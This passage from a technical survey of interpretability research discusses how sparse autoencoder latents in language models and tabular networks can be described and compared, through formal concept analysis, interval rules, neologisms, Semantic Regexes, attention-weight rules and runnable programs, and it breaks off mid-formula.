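Latent 1 has the same score everywhere, yet it is active at −2 and 2 and inactive in between. A ReLU latent cannot do this, because its active inputs all lie on one side of a boundary. In full, "latent 1 is active" means "latent 1 has a positive score, and latents 2 and 3 do not both outrank it". The reader sees one name, but the condition involves three latents, and in a dictionary of thousands it can involve all of them.

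Whether a single latent can identify a concept well also depends on the autoencoder's training data. Zhang and colleagues trained some autoencoders without any photographs of tench, then tested how well the latents could identify the fish. The best combination of Top-K latents reached an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a single latent when the training data included tench. With ReLU latents, the best F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.74, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61. Combinations of latents formed for other classes could therefore recognise most of the tench with few false matches. Tench is the easiest of the ten classes to separate, so other missing concepts may be harder to recover.

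### Formal concept analysis

If some concepts need one latent and others need several, a method that covers both cases is useful. Zhang and colleagues use formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that organises any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes. Here the objects are inputs, and an attribute is "latent $i$ is active". In their example, which has eight tokens (words or parts of words) and four latents, the concept $C$ contains the first five tokens.

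| Tokens | Active latents | In $C$? |
|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | a, b | yes |
| $t_2$, $t_3$ and $t_4$ | a, b, c | yes |
| $t_5$ | a, c, d | yes |
| $t_6$ | a, b, d | no |
| $t_7$ | a, d | no |
| $t_8$ | a | no |

The method rests on the maps $f$ (from tokens to the latents they share) and $g$ (from latents to the tokens they share), which also merge patterns with the same support. For example, $f(\{t_2, t_5\}) = \{a, c\}$ and $g(\{b, c\}) = \{t_2, t_3, t_4\}$. The two maps fit together in the following way:

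$$A \subseteq g(M) \iff M \subseteq f(A)$$

Both sides state that every latent in $M$ is active on every token in $A$.

Applying $f$ and then $g$ to a set of tokens gives its closure, the smallest set that contains those tokens and exactly matches some conjunction of latents. The closure of $\{t_2, t_5\}$ is $\{t_2, t_3, t_4, t_5\}$, because these are the tokens that activate both a and c. If a set equals its closure, the dictionary can express it exactly. The concept $C$ falls far short of this condition. Only latent a is active on all five of its tokens, and a is active on every token in the table, so the closure of $C$ is the whole table.

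A formal concept is a set of tokens paired with a set of latents such that each map turns one set into the other. This table has eight formal concepts. The broadest pairs all eight tokens with latent a. Below it are three concepts, one each for b, c and d, and each pairs all the tokens that have that latent with the latent itself and a. The next three pair $\{t_2, t_3, t_4\}$ with a, b and c, $\{t_5\}$ with a, c and d, and $\{t_6\}$ with a, b and d. The narrowest pairs the empty set with all four latents, because no token has all four. Ordered from broad to narrow, the concepts form a lattice, meaning that any two have a broadest concept below both and a narrowest concept above both. For the concepts for b and c, the one below is $\{t_2, t_3, t_4\}$ with a, b and c, and the one above is all eight tokens with a.

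A single latent and a conjunction are both positions in this lattice, and only some positions match concepts that people can name.

Real latents are rarely active on every member of a concept, so Zhang and colleagues count a latent as covering a concept if it is active on at least 70% of the members. In the table, latents a, b and c cover $C$. Intersecting all three leaves only three of the five members, so they usually take the smallest cover instead, which here is c. It is active on four of the five members and nothing else. They call the tokens c is active on the concept's node.

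### Looking for the letter b in a language model

Zhang and colleagues applied this method to 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. The inputs were the 168,964 entries in the model's vocabulary made up only of English letters, with or without a leading space, and the concepts were the 26 possible first letters. A linear classifier trained on the layer's activation vectors identified the first letter 95.8% of the time, so the layer does contain this information.

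Even so, only 5% of the 936 combinations of autoencoder and letter had a node that matched the letter with at least 70% precision and recall. In 55%, the node contained the letter and no other complete letter. These nodes typically held 97% of the letter's tokens, plus enough others to make them 2.7 times as large as the letter. Choosing the latent with the highest F1 instead of the smallest cover still gave a match in only 5% of cases.

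The extra tokens in the node for "b" include "getBean" and "listBox", and nodes in general tend to contain tokens with the letter in second place. The latents seem to stand for something like "this letter near the start", which is easy to understand but is not the concept the researchers were looking for.

To describe such sets in words, they gave a language model 30 tokens from inside each set and 30 from outside it, and asked for a rule of at most 20 words. In a separate query, they gave the model the rule without these examples and had it select the matching tokens from a held-out sample. A rule for "b" scored 0.93 on the held-out sample but had an F1 of 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

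Like a balanced sample of nodes in BA2, this sample contained a fixed number of tokens from each group, so it left out many of the tokens that a rule wrongly matches. If a rule matches 95% of the 5,000 tokens that activate a latent and 5% of the other 155,000, its F1 is 0.95 on a balanced sample and 0.54 on the whole vocabulary.

The node can also be inactive on examples of the concept. In one Top-K autoencoder with about 4,000 latents, the latent for "s" was inactive on 682 of the test tokens that start with "s". For 306 of these, including "stasis", a latent for the letter sequence "st" was active instead. Researchers call this feature absorption. The "st" latent is not simply a narrower version of the "s" latent, because it is also active on "RestController", which doesn't start with "s". In Top-K autoencoders, the missing latent usually had a positive score but ranked too low to stay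 active. So a reader can't conclude from an inactive "s" latent that the word doesn't start with "s".

### What two latents mean together

Single latents often miss the intended concept, but their intersections may still express it. Zhang and colleagues tried the concept "has a leading space and a capital first letter" in all 36 autoencoders, and no single latent in any of them reached an F1 above 0.7. In 36% of the autoencoders, the intersection of the nodes for "leading space" and "capital letter" exceeded that score. This intersection is a conjunction in the original sense, and it is easy to read because each part already has a name.

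They also worked in the other direction, starting from 120 pairs of latents that are active together much more often than chance would predict. A readable rule described the intersection with an F1 above 0.7 for 37 of the pairs, or 31%. A language model then judged how each of these intersections related to its two latents:

| Relation | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evident common meaning | 14 | Names from the ancient world, and words for "outdated", give words about ancient times |
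| Part of the common meaning | 16 | (none given) |
| A new concept | 7 | Forms of "add", and verbs of sorting, give verbs such as "add", "insert" and "delete" (F1 0.94) |

At the other extreme, six of the 120 intersections had no pattern that the language model could describe.

The seven new concepts matter most to anyone who hopes to read latents one at a time, because someone with a perfect description of both latents would not have predicted the intersection. However, the finding that the two latents had nothing in common came from a language model, whose judgements were not very reliable. It rated the intersection as capturing the shared meaning for 38% of the well-described pairs and 37% of the others. "Add" and "sort" are both things one does to a list, so a person might have guessed that intersection.

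For comparison with the 31%, when Zhang and colleagues tested random single latents, a rule passed the held-out test for 26% of them. The two tests used different measures and the pairs were not a random sample, but these results don't suggest that intersections are much harder to describe than single latents.

### The round trip

Translating a human concept into a node and back should ideally return the same concept. Zhang and colleagues tested this by finding the node for each of 1,628 human concepts, then looking for the smallest human concept that contained at least 70% of that node. They got the original concept back only 0.3% of the time. For letters, the figure was 6%.

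The 0.3% sounds worse than it is, because 1,420 of the 1,628 concepts are two-letter or three-letter beginnings of words, such as "str". Few people would expect a language model to devote a latent to each of these. The way they fail is more informative than the percentage. A person would file words starting with "tw" under "t", but in one autoencoder their node is the one for "w". This is because the "w" latent is active on words with "w" near the start, including these, and is smaller than the "t" latent. So "tw" belongs under both letters in the autoencoder's dictionary.

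Lists of everyday words behaved similarly. Weekdays had latents of their own, but these mostly lay outside the node for "time".

Going from latents to words works better. When a latent lay inside another that was active on less than 1% of tokens, the broader one was a more general term in 70% of the tested pairs, as with "Reuters" and "CNN" under "news media". But 87% of the latents that lay inside another lay inside a very broad one, and in those pairs the broader latent was almost never a more general term. Part of the difference between the two directions comes from the test, because a language model can describe any set of tokens, while a search for a node can only choose among latents that exist.

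### Reading all the active latents as a list

Another way to avoid conjunctions would be to treat the active latents for an input as a list of its properties. If that worked, "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Artur Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns, adding up to five adjectives to each. They looked only at the latents active on the noun itself, and measured the share that an adjective switches off:

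$$R^{(k)} = \frac{|F(t_0) \setminus F(t_k)|}{|F(t_0)|}$$

where $F(t_0)$ is the set of active latents for the plain noun and $F(t_k)$ the set after $k$ adjectives. If 50 latents are active for "shovel" and 15 of them are off in "yellow shovel", the rate is 0.3. A shovel is no less of a shovel for being yellow, so the rate should be near zero.

Bolik and colleagues found that the sets changed in ways that differed substantially from what people would expect. Sufficiently large autoencoders did behave as hoped on artificial data built from known features, so the problem lies in real language models or in how autoencoders fit them. A Top-K autoencoder cannot pass the test, even in principle, once all $k$ places are full, because each new latent must replace an old one.

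They also compared words by how much their sets of active latents overlapped. In most of the settings they tried, the best grouping based on this overlap matched human categories less well than the best grouping based on the original vectors. Within a category, the overlap had almost no relation to people's judgments of how typical each member is, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

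### XNNTab: interval rules for latents

Language models can describe latents in words, and researchers have also tried structured descriptions. Latents for tables of measurements are simpler to describe because the columns already have names. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) describes latents with intervals on those columns, much as INSIDE-GNN describes the nodes that support a pattern. It also builds the latents into the network, so that predictions depend only on them.

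Training has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network. Its last hidden layer produces a vector $h$, and a weight matrix $W$ turns $h$ into class scores.
2. Train a ReLU sparse autoencoder to reconstruct $h$ from latent activations $a$. Its decoder is a matrix $M^\top$, so the reconstruction is $\hat{h} = M^\top a$.
3. Freeze everything except $W$, and retrain $W$ to make predictions from $\hat{h}$.
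4. Multiply the two matrices. Since $W\hat{h} = WM^\top a$, the matrix $W' = WM^\top$ leads straight from latents to class scores.

Each class score is then a weighted sum of latent activations, and the weights in $W'$ show how much each latent counts for or against a class.

To describe a latent, Elhadri and colleagues collect the rows of the table that activate it most strongly and run Skope-rules, a program that searches for short conjunctions of conditions. They require a precision of 1, so a rule may not fit any row outside this group. They try five cut-offs for "strongly" and keep the one that produces rules for the most latents.

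The table shows the average F1 over classes on seven datasets. The readable baseline is the better of logistic regression and a decision tree. XGBoost is a widely used method that combines many trees.

| Dataset | Readable baseline | XNNTab | Ordinary network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
| Churn (bank customers) | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
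| Credit | 0.701 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| Spambase (emails) | 0.921 | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Covertype (forests) | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.942 |
| Gesture | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.638 |
| Car | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

Replacing the last hidden layer with latents barely reduced accuracy. XNNTab beat the readable baseline on six datasets and matched it on Credit. It scored below XGBoost on all but one dataset.

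Each rule is easy to read on its own. On Adult, the rule for one latent is "capital gain above 34,569". On Spambase, one rule requires many exclamation marks, many dollar signs and a run of more than 42 capital letters, a combination most people would recognise as spam.

The rules only partly describe the latents. The capital-gain rule fits 153 of the 212 people who strongly activate its latent. Another rule, for women aged 18 or under who work fewer than 25 hours a week, fits only 236 of 978. Everyone who meets that rule's conditions strongly activates the latent, but the rule leaves about three quarters of the strong activations unexplained. The rules also don't cover weaker activations, which still count in the class scores, as do the unexplained strong ones.

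Elhadri and colleagues report that some latents receive no rule, either because they are never or rarely active or because the program finds no rule that is precise enough. On Spambase, the full list has rules for five of the ten latents. Every active latent contributes to the prediction, with or without a rule, so the model they call "fully interpretable" is interpretable only where latents have rules.

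Explaining a single prediction can also take a lot of reading. The average number of active latents is 3.3 on Spambase, 28.7 on Adult and 115 on Covertype. At about 2.2 conditions per rule, a Covertype prediction would involve around 250 conditions. Many of them may nearly repeat each other. On Adult, for example, three rules describe unmarried people with limited education, with maximum ages of 37, 34 and 31. XNNTab replaces conjunctions of anonymous units with a weighted list of readable conjunctions, which is a clear improvement for Spambase but a doubtful one for Covertype.

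### When no word fits

All the translations so far end in terms that people already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that existing terms are not enough in general, because people and machines share some concepts but each also have concepts the other lacks. Their example of a machine concept is the pattern behind the 37th move in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which surprised top players and has yet to be described in general terms. They also note that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts, citing earlier research that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

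They also warn that familiar words can mislead. Researchers gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a unit that tracks whether a text is positive or negative. Readers may assume from the name that the unit matches the human idea of sentiment, and a new word would remind them that it may not. The letter nodes in Gemma-2-2B support this point, since "the b latent" is a natural name but is wrong about "getBean".

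Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words that both people and models can use. They add one word to a language model's vocabulary, freeze the model's existing weights, and train only the new word's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model. They train it on pairs of better and worse responses to prompts that contain the word. In one experiment, the better responses were those that the model itself rated highly, so the word came to mean "good" by the model's own ratings. When they asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, the model rated its responses 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite.

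A new word makes a concept easy to refer to, but at first it tells a reader no more about the concept than "unit 7" does. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. People would have to learn the word from examples, as they learn other words.

Existing words may be enough if people combine them. English has no single word for "the letter b near the start", and nobody needs one. Hewitt and colleagues discuss this objection and accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though the description could be long. They answer that long descriptions are hard to use. Without the word "house", people would have to explain the idea every time and could not build words like "houseboat" from it. On this view, the disagreement is mostly about convenience, and it matters most for concepts that come up often.

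Zhang's experiment gives some support to each side. A short phrase describes the intersection for "add", "insert" and "delete" almost perfectly. For the letter nodes that were too wide, four simple phrases and the language model's own rule all had an F1 between 0.55 and 0.65, so even a description that seemed good missed much of what the latent does. Zhang and colleagues suggest that lattice positions that have no human name are natural candidates for new words.

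A follow-up by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, compared new words with descriptions directly. They trained new words for seven kinds of response, including short, flattering and deliberately wrong ones, and then asked the model to explain in English what each word meant. To test an explanation, they put it in the prompt in place of the word. They measured how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples it closed:

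| Kind of response | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A composed description therefore did nearly as well as a new word on average, and much better than any single existing word. It failed for the habit of saying "like". A person could easily describe that habit in English, so the failure came from the model's explanation rather than from a limit of the language.

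Some of the synonyms would mislead a person. For the word that meant "answer in a single sentence", the model gave "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened the answers of Gemini, a different Google model. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

People had chosen all seven kinds of response and could name them in advance, so the comparison can't show how well a description would work for a concept that only the machine has.

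## Does a structured language make descriptions easier to compare than plain English?

A sparse autoencoder for a language model can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers have another language model write the descriptions. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) traces this approach to a 2023 proposal to label every unit in GPT-2 XL.

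The describing model receives short passages that strongly activate the latent. One common prompt lists each token of five passages with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and the model completes the sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find". Another prompt shows 20 passages with markers around the most active words, and the model writes a short summary of what they have in common. The result is a phrase or sentence in ordinary English, which is easy to read but hard to compare with other descriptions.

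### One latent, several sentences

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, had a language model describe about 240 latents of the small model Pythia-160M several times, using a new random sample of activating passages each time. They measured how close two descriptions were in meaning on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Descriptions of the same latent averaged 0.89. When two different language models wrote them, the average was 0.85, and when the passages came from different collections of text, it was 0.84. Deliberate rewordings of a single description averaged 0.94, so the new samples changed more than the wording.

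English descriptions can also be too broad. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, give the example of a latent in Qwen3-4B whose published description was negative contractions with "n't". The latent responds to "can't", but it was inactive when they tried "won't" and "don't". Someone comparing its description with that of a real detector of negative contractions would wrongly conclude that the two do the same thing.

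The opposite mistake is also easy to make. *NeuronScope* (2026) lists several descriptions for one unit, including one for the "#" that starts a comment in Python code and another for the first character of a new line that begins a comment. A reader cannot tell whether these two descriptions refer to the same thing.

### The Semantic Regex language

In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replace English sentences with a small formal language, named after the regular expressions, or regexes, that programmers use to search for patterns in text. They designed the language by looking through thousands of latents on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues them, and adding an element when a recurring pattern required it.

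| Element | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol: an exact string | `[:symbol color:]` | "color" in "a splash of color" |
| Lexeme: any form of a word | `[:lexeme color:]` | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field: anything in a category of meaning | `[:field color:]` | "red", "blue" |
| Context: a topic the passage must have | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies" |
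| Sequence: one element directly after another | `[:lexeme color:][:field color:]` | "colored yellow" |
| Optional marker: the element before "?" may be missing | `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` | "a red rose", "a daisy" |

The language also has alternation, a vertical bar that means "or". For example, `[:field color:]([:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:])[:field color:]` matches both "black and white" and "green or yellow".

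One of Boggust and colleagues' examples shows how to translate an English description. The description is of time durations associated with prison sentences, and it adds that these range from months to years. Typical passages contain "30 years in prison", "four years behind bars" and "7 months of jail time". The durations have no word in common, so neither a symbol nor a lexeme covers them all, but they all belong to the field "duration". The passages also share a topic that the word "duration" does not imply, so the translation needs a context:

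`@{:context prison sentences:}([:field duration:])`

This description matches "spent four years behind bars" but not "spent four years living in California". It leaves out the remark about months and years, so it also covers ten days in jail. A reader can see this immediately and test it, whereas the English description leaves it unclear whether the range is a condition or just a comment.

Other translations are much shorter than the English. One English description covers the digits 54 and their use as "a year, time, or numeric reference frequently associated with events". The regex translation, `[:symbol 54:]`, includes only the digits.

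### Accuracy, length and repeatability

Boggust and colleagues compared the regexes with English descriptions from both prompts, using 100 latents per layer from one dictionary for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini wrote and scored all the descriptions. The table shows average scores on four of the six measures and includes only the smaller of the two Gemma dictionaries. "English (tokens)" is the prompt that lists activations, and "English (passages)" is the one with marked passages.

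| Measure | GPT-2: English (tokens) | GPT-2: English (passages) | GPT-2: regex | Gemma: English (tokens) | Gemma: English (passages) | Gemma: regex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity: does text written from the description activate the latent? | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Detection: does the description pick out activating passages? | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
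| Purity: do strong activations occur only where the description fits? | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Faithfulness: does amplifying the latent produce text that fits? | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

They conclude that the regexes are on a par with English. That is fair for clarity, but the regexes score somewhat lower than the better English prompt on detection and much lower on purity and faithfulness. Their statistical test, with a 5% margin, confirmed parity in five of the 18 combinations of measure and dictionary.

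The structured language may not be the only cause of the gap. The regex prompt contained 10 passages, while the better English prompt contained 20, and the describing model had to learn the structured language from a short definition and four examples. Using the stronger GPT-4o for both writing and scoring left the difference in purity almost unchanged.

The regexes have a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for English descriptions prompted with marked passages and 55 for those prompted with listed tokens. Changing the English prompt therefore achieves most of the reduction from 139 characters.

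Repeatability is the more important result for comparison. Boggust and colleagues took five latents from each layer of GPT-2 Small and generated five descriptions of each from different random samples of its activating passages. The regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for English descriptions generated from listed tokens and 0.0% for English descriptions generated from marked passages.

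Requiring identical wording undercounts matches between English descriptions, because two sentences can differ and mean the same. However, a computer can easily find identical strings among thousands of descriptions. Boggust and colleagues describe two latents in different layers of Gemma-2-2B that both activate on "Advertisement". Their English descriptions are "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", but both latents have the regex `[:symbol Advertisement:]`. A search for identical strings will still miss many such pairs, because regexes for the same latent differ about two thirds of the time.

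Limiting the choice of words seems to help in other settings too. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) found that language models explain their own decisions more consistently when they must pick factors from a fixed list than when they can name them freely.

A description can be repeatable without being useful. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) labels each latent with the five tokens that activate it most. A latent always gets the same label from the same text collection, but the reader has to guess what the five tokens have in common.

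### Counting components to compare layers

A regex is made of separate components, so one can count them. `[:symbol 54:]` has one, and the regex for prison sentences has two. Boggust and colleagues generated regexes for 1,000 latents per layer and found that the average number of components rises from early to late layers. The descriptions also become more abstract, since lexemes become rarer and fields more common. The length of an English description would be a poor substitute for this count because it depends so much on the prompt.

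The count measures a latent only indirectly, though, through its description. A latent that responds to several unrelated things also needs a long regex, with the alternatives joined by "or", so the increase could partly mean that late-layer latents are more mixed.

### Can people use the regexes?

Boggust and colleagues also ran a study with 24 AI experts from their own organisation. They chose 12 latents from GPT-2 Small for which both the English description and the regex were accurate. Each expert received three English descriptions and three regexes, all for different latents. For each one, the expert wrote three phrases that should activate the latent and one near miss that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation of the near miss, so a high score means the expert understood which phrases activate the latent and which fall just short.

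The experts did as well or better with regexes on nine of the 12 latents. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only about six people saw each description. If the two formats were equally good, chance alone would produce nine or more such latents at least 7% of the time. Boggust and colleagues intended the study mainly to show how people interpret the descriptions.

Some of the experts' mistakes show how extra detail can mislead. One latent is active on forms of "expected to", and its English description added that the phrase indicates anticipation or prediction. So one expert offered a sentence about not knowing what the phrase "expected to" means as a near miss, but it activated the latent strongly. The regex `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` does not suggest this mistake. Another expert took a description of times in the "p.m." format to mean any time in the evening and left out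 "p.m.", which everyone who saw the regex included.

English descriptions did much better for two latents, one of which is active on days of the week inside full sentences. Many experts given the regex `[:field days of the week:]` wrote only "Monday", which activated the latent slightly. The English description mentioned specific events, so people wrote longer phrases.

### What the language does not settle

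A latent can have several correct regexes. For example, `@{:context Germany:}([:symbol German:])` is a needlessly complicated way to write `[:symbol German:]`. The language also does not specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` matches "Fruit" as well, and the describing model sometimes lists both spellings and sometimes only one.

A regex can also be too short. `[:field musician:]` describes a latent that is active on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but a reader would also expect it to respond to "guitarist". A field can include kinds of a thing, such as "rose" for flowers, or individual examples, such as surnames for `[:field last name:]`, and the notation does not distinguish them. The terms inside the brackets are still English words and can be just as vague as others.

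Alternation works well enough for latents that respond to two things, as in `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]`, but the output becomes incoherent for heavily polysemantic latents. One regex reported by Boggust and colleagues uses "or" to join "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then", an arrow and other symbols, all in the context "syntax".

Some of these lists may be explained by the latent's effect on the output, which a regex does not describe. The unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for questions about a password cracker and about the fourth Gospel. A regex would need an odd alternation to match those inputs, but "adds John" describes the unit's output. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an agent that writes three linked descriptions of each latent, covering what activates it, what it contributes to the output, and how the two are related.

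The language also lacks negation, so it has no way to write "unless". This matters for some of the latents in the next group.

### Rules taken from the weights

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) look for rules in the network's weights instead of asking a language model to summarise examples. They study attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head divides its attention among these tokens in shares that add up to 1.

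They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 Small. For each output latent, they then looked for pairs of input latents that would activate it, one on an earlier token ($k$) and one on the current token ($q$). Two numbers determine the effect of a pair:

$$\mathrm{value}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u, \qquad \mathrm{attention}(q,k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k$$

Here $d_k$ and $d_q$ are the directions of the input latents, $u$ is the direction of the output latent, and the $W$ matrices are the head's learned weights. The first number, the value, measures how much attending to $k$ raises the output latent. The second, the attention, measures how strongly $q$ attends to $k$. If both are positive, they give a rule of the form "$k$ … $q$ → active". One latent in the first layer has the rule "If … then", with a value of 0.139 and an attention of 0.132.

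Most latents need many such rules joined by "or". About 100 rules are enough to describe a majority of latents well. That is a long description, but a person can read each rule separately.

If attention to $k$ is strong but its value is negative, the rule describes something that suppresses the latent. For example, one latent is normally active at the end of web addresses, with the rule ":// … com". The token "twitter" receives more attention than "://" (0.097 compared with 0.079) and has a slightly negative value, so it takes attention away from "://" and weakens the latent. The full description is "a web address, unless 'twitter' appears". Someone who looked only at strongly activating passages would be unlikely to suspect this exception, because "twitter" would be missing from them.

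Friedman and colleagues found such exceptions for more than a quarter of the latents in the first layer. They checked these exceptions by adding the suppressing word to the start of passages, and activation fell further with each copy. They also found a few latents whose activation depends on how many times a word appears, including one that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

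These rules can show how two latents of the same head differ, for example when one is for all web addresses and the other is for all except Twitter's. They are less useful for comparing latents in different layers, because a rule in a later layer refers to input latents that need descriptions of their own. Later layers also need more rules, and the rules fit less well, which is consistent with the increase in regex components. Friedman and colleagues note that the autoencoders could be partly responsible.

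### Programs that can be run

Checking whether a word belongs to `[:field duration:]` requires a person or a language model. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) use descriptions that a computer can run. They showed a language model examples of where an attention head attends and had it write a Python function that predicts the head's attention for any sentence. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in BERT, GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Llama 3.2 3B.

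They score a program by comparing its predicted attention $\hat{A}$ with the real attention $A$:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

If a head gives two tokens 0.8 and 0.2 of its attention and the program predicts 1 and 0, the score is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67.

Any program can be tested on any head, so Hayes and colleagues looked for the best program for each head among all those written for its model. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, the best program was one written for a different head. Switching to it raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.61 in GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.67 in TinyLlama. (Elsewhere in the same article, the averages for the best programs are 0.69 and 0.74.)

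If two heads have the same best program and both fit it closely, they behave alike, even if they are in different layers. Hayes and colleagues also compare four models this way, and in all of them, simple programs based on position, such as "attend to the first token", appear in the earliest layers. But they warn that heads in the same broad category can still behave quite differently on some tokens.

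In GPT-2, the programs fit late layers better than early ones, whereas the regexes become more complicated in late layers. These results are compatible because the programs describe which tokens a head attends to, while the regexes describe what a latent activates on. Whether later layers are "more complex" therefore depends on whether we are describing attention patterns or latents.

### Agents that test descriptions and search for latents

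Han and colleagues found the "can't" latent with an agent, a language model that plans and runs its own experiments. The agent starts with four possible explanations for a latent and writes a test sentence for each. It then measures the latent's activation and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. The final descriptions are in English, but a narrower finding is easier to write as a regex, which here would be roughly `[:symbol can:][:symbol 't:]`.

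*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) adds a way to search for latents when the user doesn't know which one to look at. If a user asks for latents related to Spanish, the agent runs prompts in Spanish and other languages through the model. It tests whether each latent's activations are higher on the Spanish prompts and ranks those that show a large difference. Another agent then refines their descriptions. One vague description became "Spanish verb forms expressing desire".

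The search compares latents by their behaviour on the same prompts, so readers can look for counterparts in different layers or models without relying on how descriptions are worded. It also works on individual units. In a language model trained to have few nonzero weights, it found units for particular kinds of Python syntax, including some that other researchers had already found by hand.

The evidence that refinement improves descriptions is weaker than it looks. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked each original description against four refined versions, so a refined version would come first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. A refined version actually came first for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Individual cases are more convincing. For example, refinement revealed that a latent described as "knowledge and understanding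 expressions" about technology mainly responds to informal French.

When two explanations of a latent do about equally well, the agent reports both and marks the latent as polysemantic. One such latent fits both "coding snippets and equations" and terms from medical research. Readers comparing latents should treat the two explanations as separate entries, since another latent may match only one of them.

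### When two latents have the same description

Different latents can have the same description even in a perfectly repeatable language. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 latents in 18 places in the two models.

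McCann measures how much a label reveals about which latent it belongs to. With $N$ latents, and $n_a$ of them sharing label $a$, the information in bits is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

For four latents of which two share a label, this is $2 - \frac{2}{4} \times 1 = 1.5$ bits out of a possible 2. For the 722 latents, it is 6.65 bits out of a possible 9.5. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven latents, and the label "plural nouns" alone accounts for almost a third of those bits.

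The most common labels nearly all concern singular and plural forms, so a more varied sample would probably have fewer repeats. McCann expects labels written by language models to have at least as many repeats. This seems unlikely for long English sentences, at least if repeats must match word for word, because Boggust and colleagues never got the same sentence twice, even for a single latent.

The concern is more serious for Semantic Regexes. Having fewer expressions to choose from makes one latent more likely to get the same regex twice, but it also makes two different latents more likely to share a regex. The two latents with the regex `[:symbol Advertisement:]` may be redundant, or one may be active only in certain kinds of text, which the regex doesn't specify. Running both on the same passages and calculating the Jaccard index of their supports would help determine which is true.

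## How can a description be tested against the network?

Two latents with the same description may respond to different inputs, and a description may fit neither of them. Even a description that fits may name something that has no effect on the latents, and the latents may have no effect on the output. A translated pattern therefore makes three claims, each of which needs its own test:

| Claim | For the house pattern in BA2 | Test |
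|---|---|---|
| The pattern matters to the output | The network relies on the nodes where the six units are active when it answers "house" | Remove those nodes, or switch off the units, and see whether the decision changes |
| The description fits the pattern | The six units are active together at floor corners and almost nowhere else | Compare the two sets of nodes, preferably on new graphs |
| The property triggers the units | The units are active because the node has two neighbours and touches one triangle | Change the property, keep everything else the same, and see whether the units switch off |

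### Does the pattern matter to the output?

Researchers who explain graph networks usually test an explanation by deleting parts of the input graph. The part identified in the explanation is called the mask, and they run the network once on the graph with the mask removed and once on the mask alone. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues turned INSIDE-GNN's rules into masks in several ways. The simplest mask contains the nodes that match a rule and the edges attached to them. Others contain the ego-graphs around those nodes, or only the five or ten edges closest to them.

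For $N$ graphs, let $g_i$ be a graph, $m_i$ its mask, $g_i \setminus m_i$ what remains without the mask, and $\hat{y}$ the network's decision. Then

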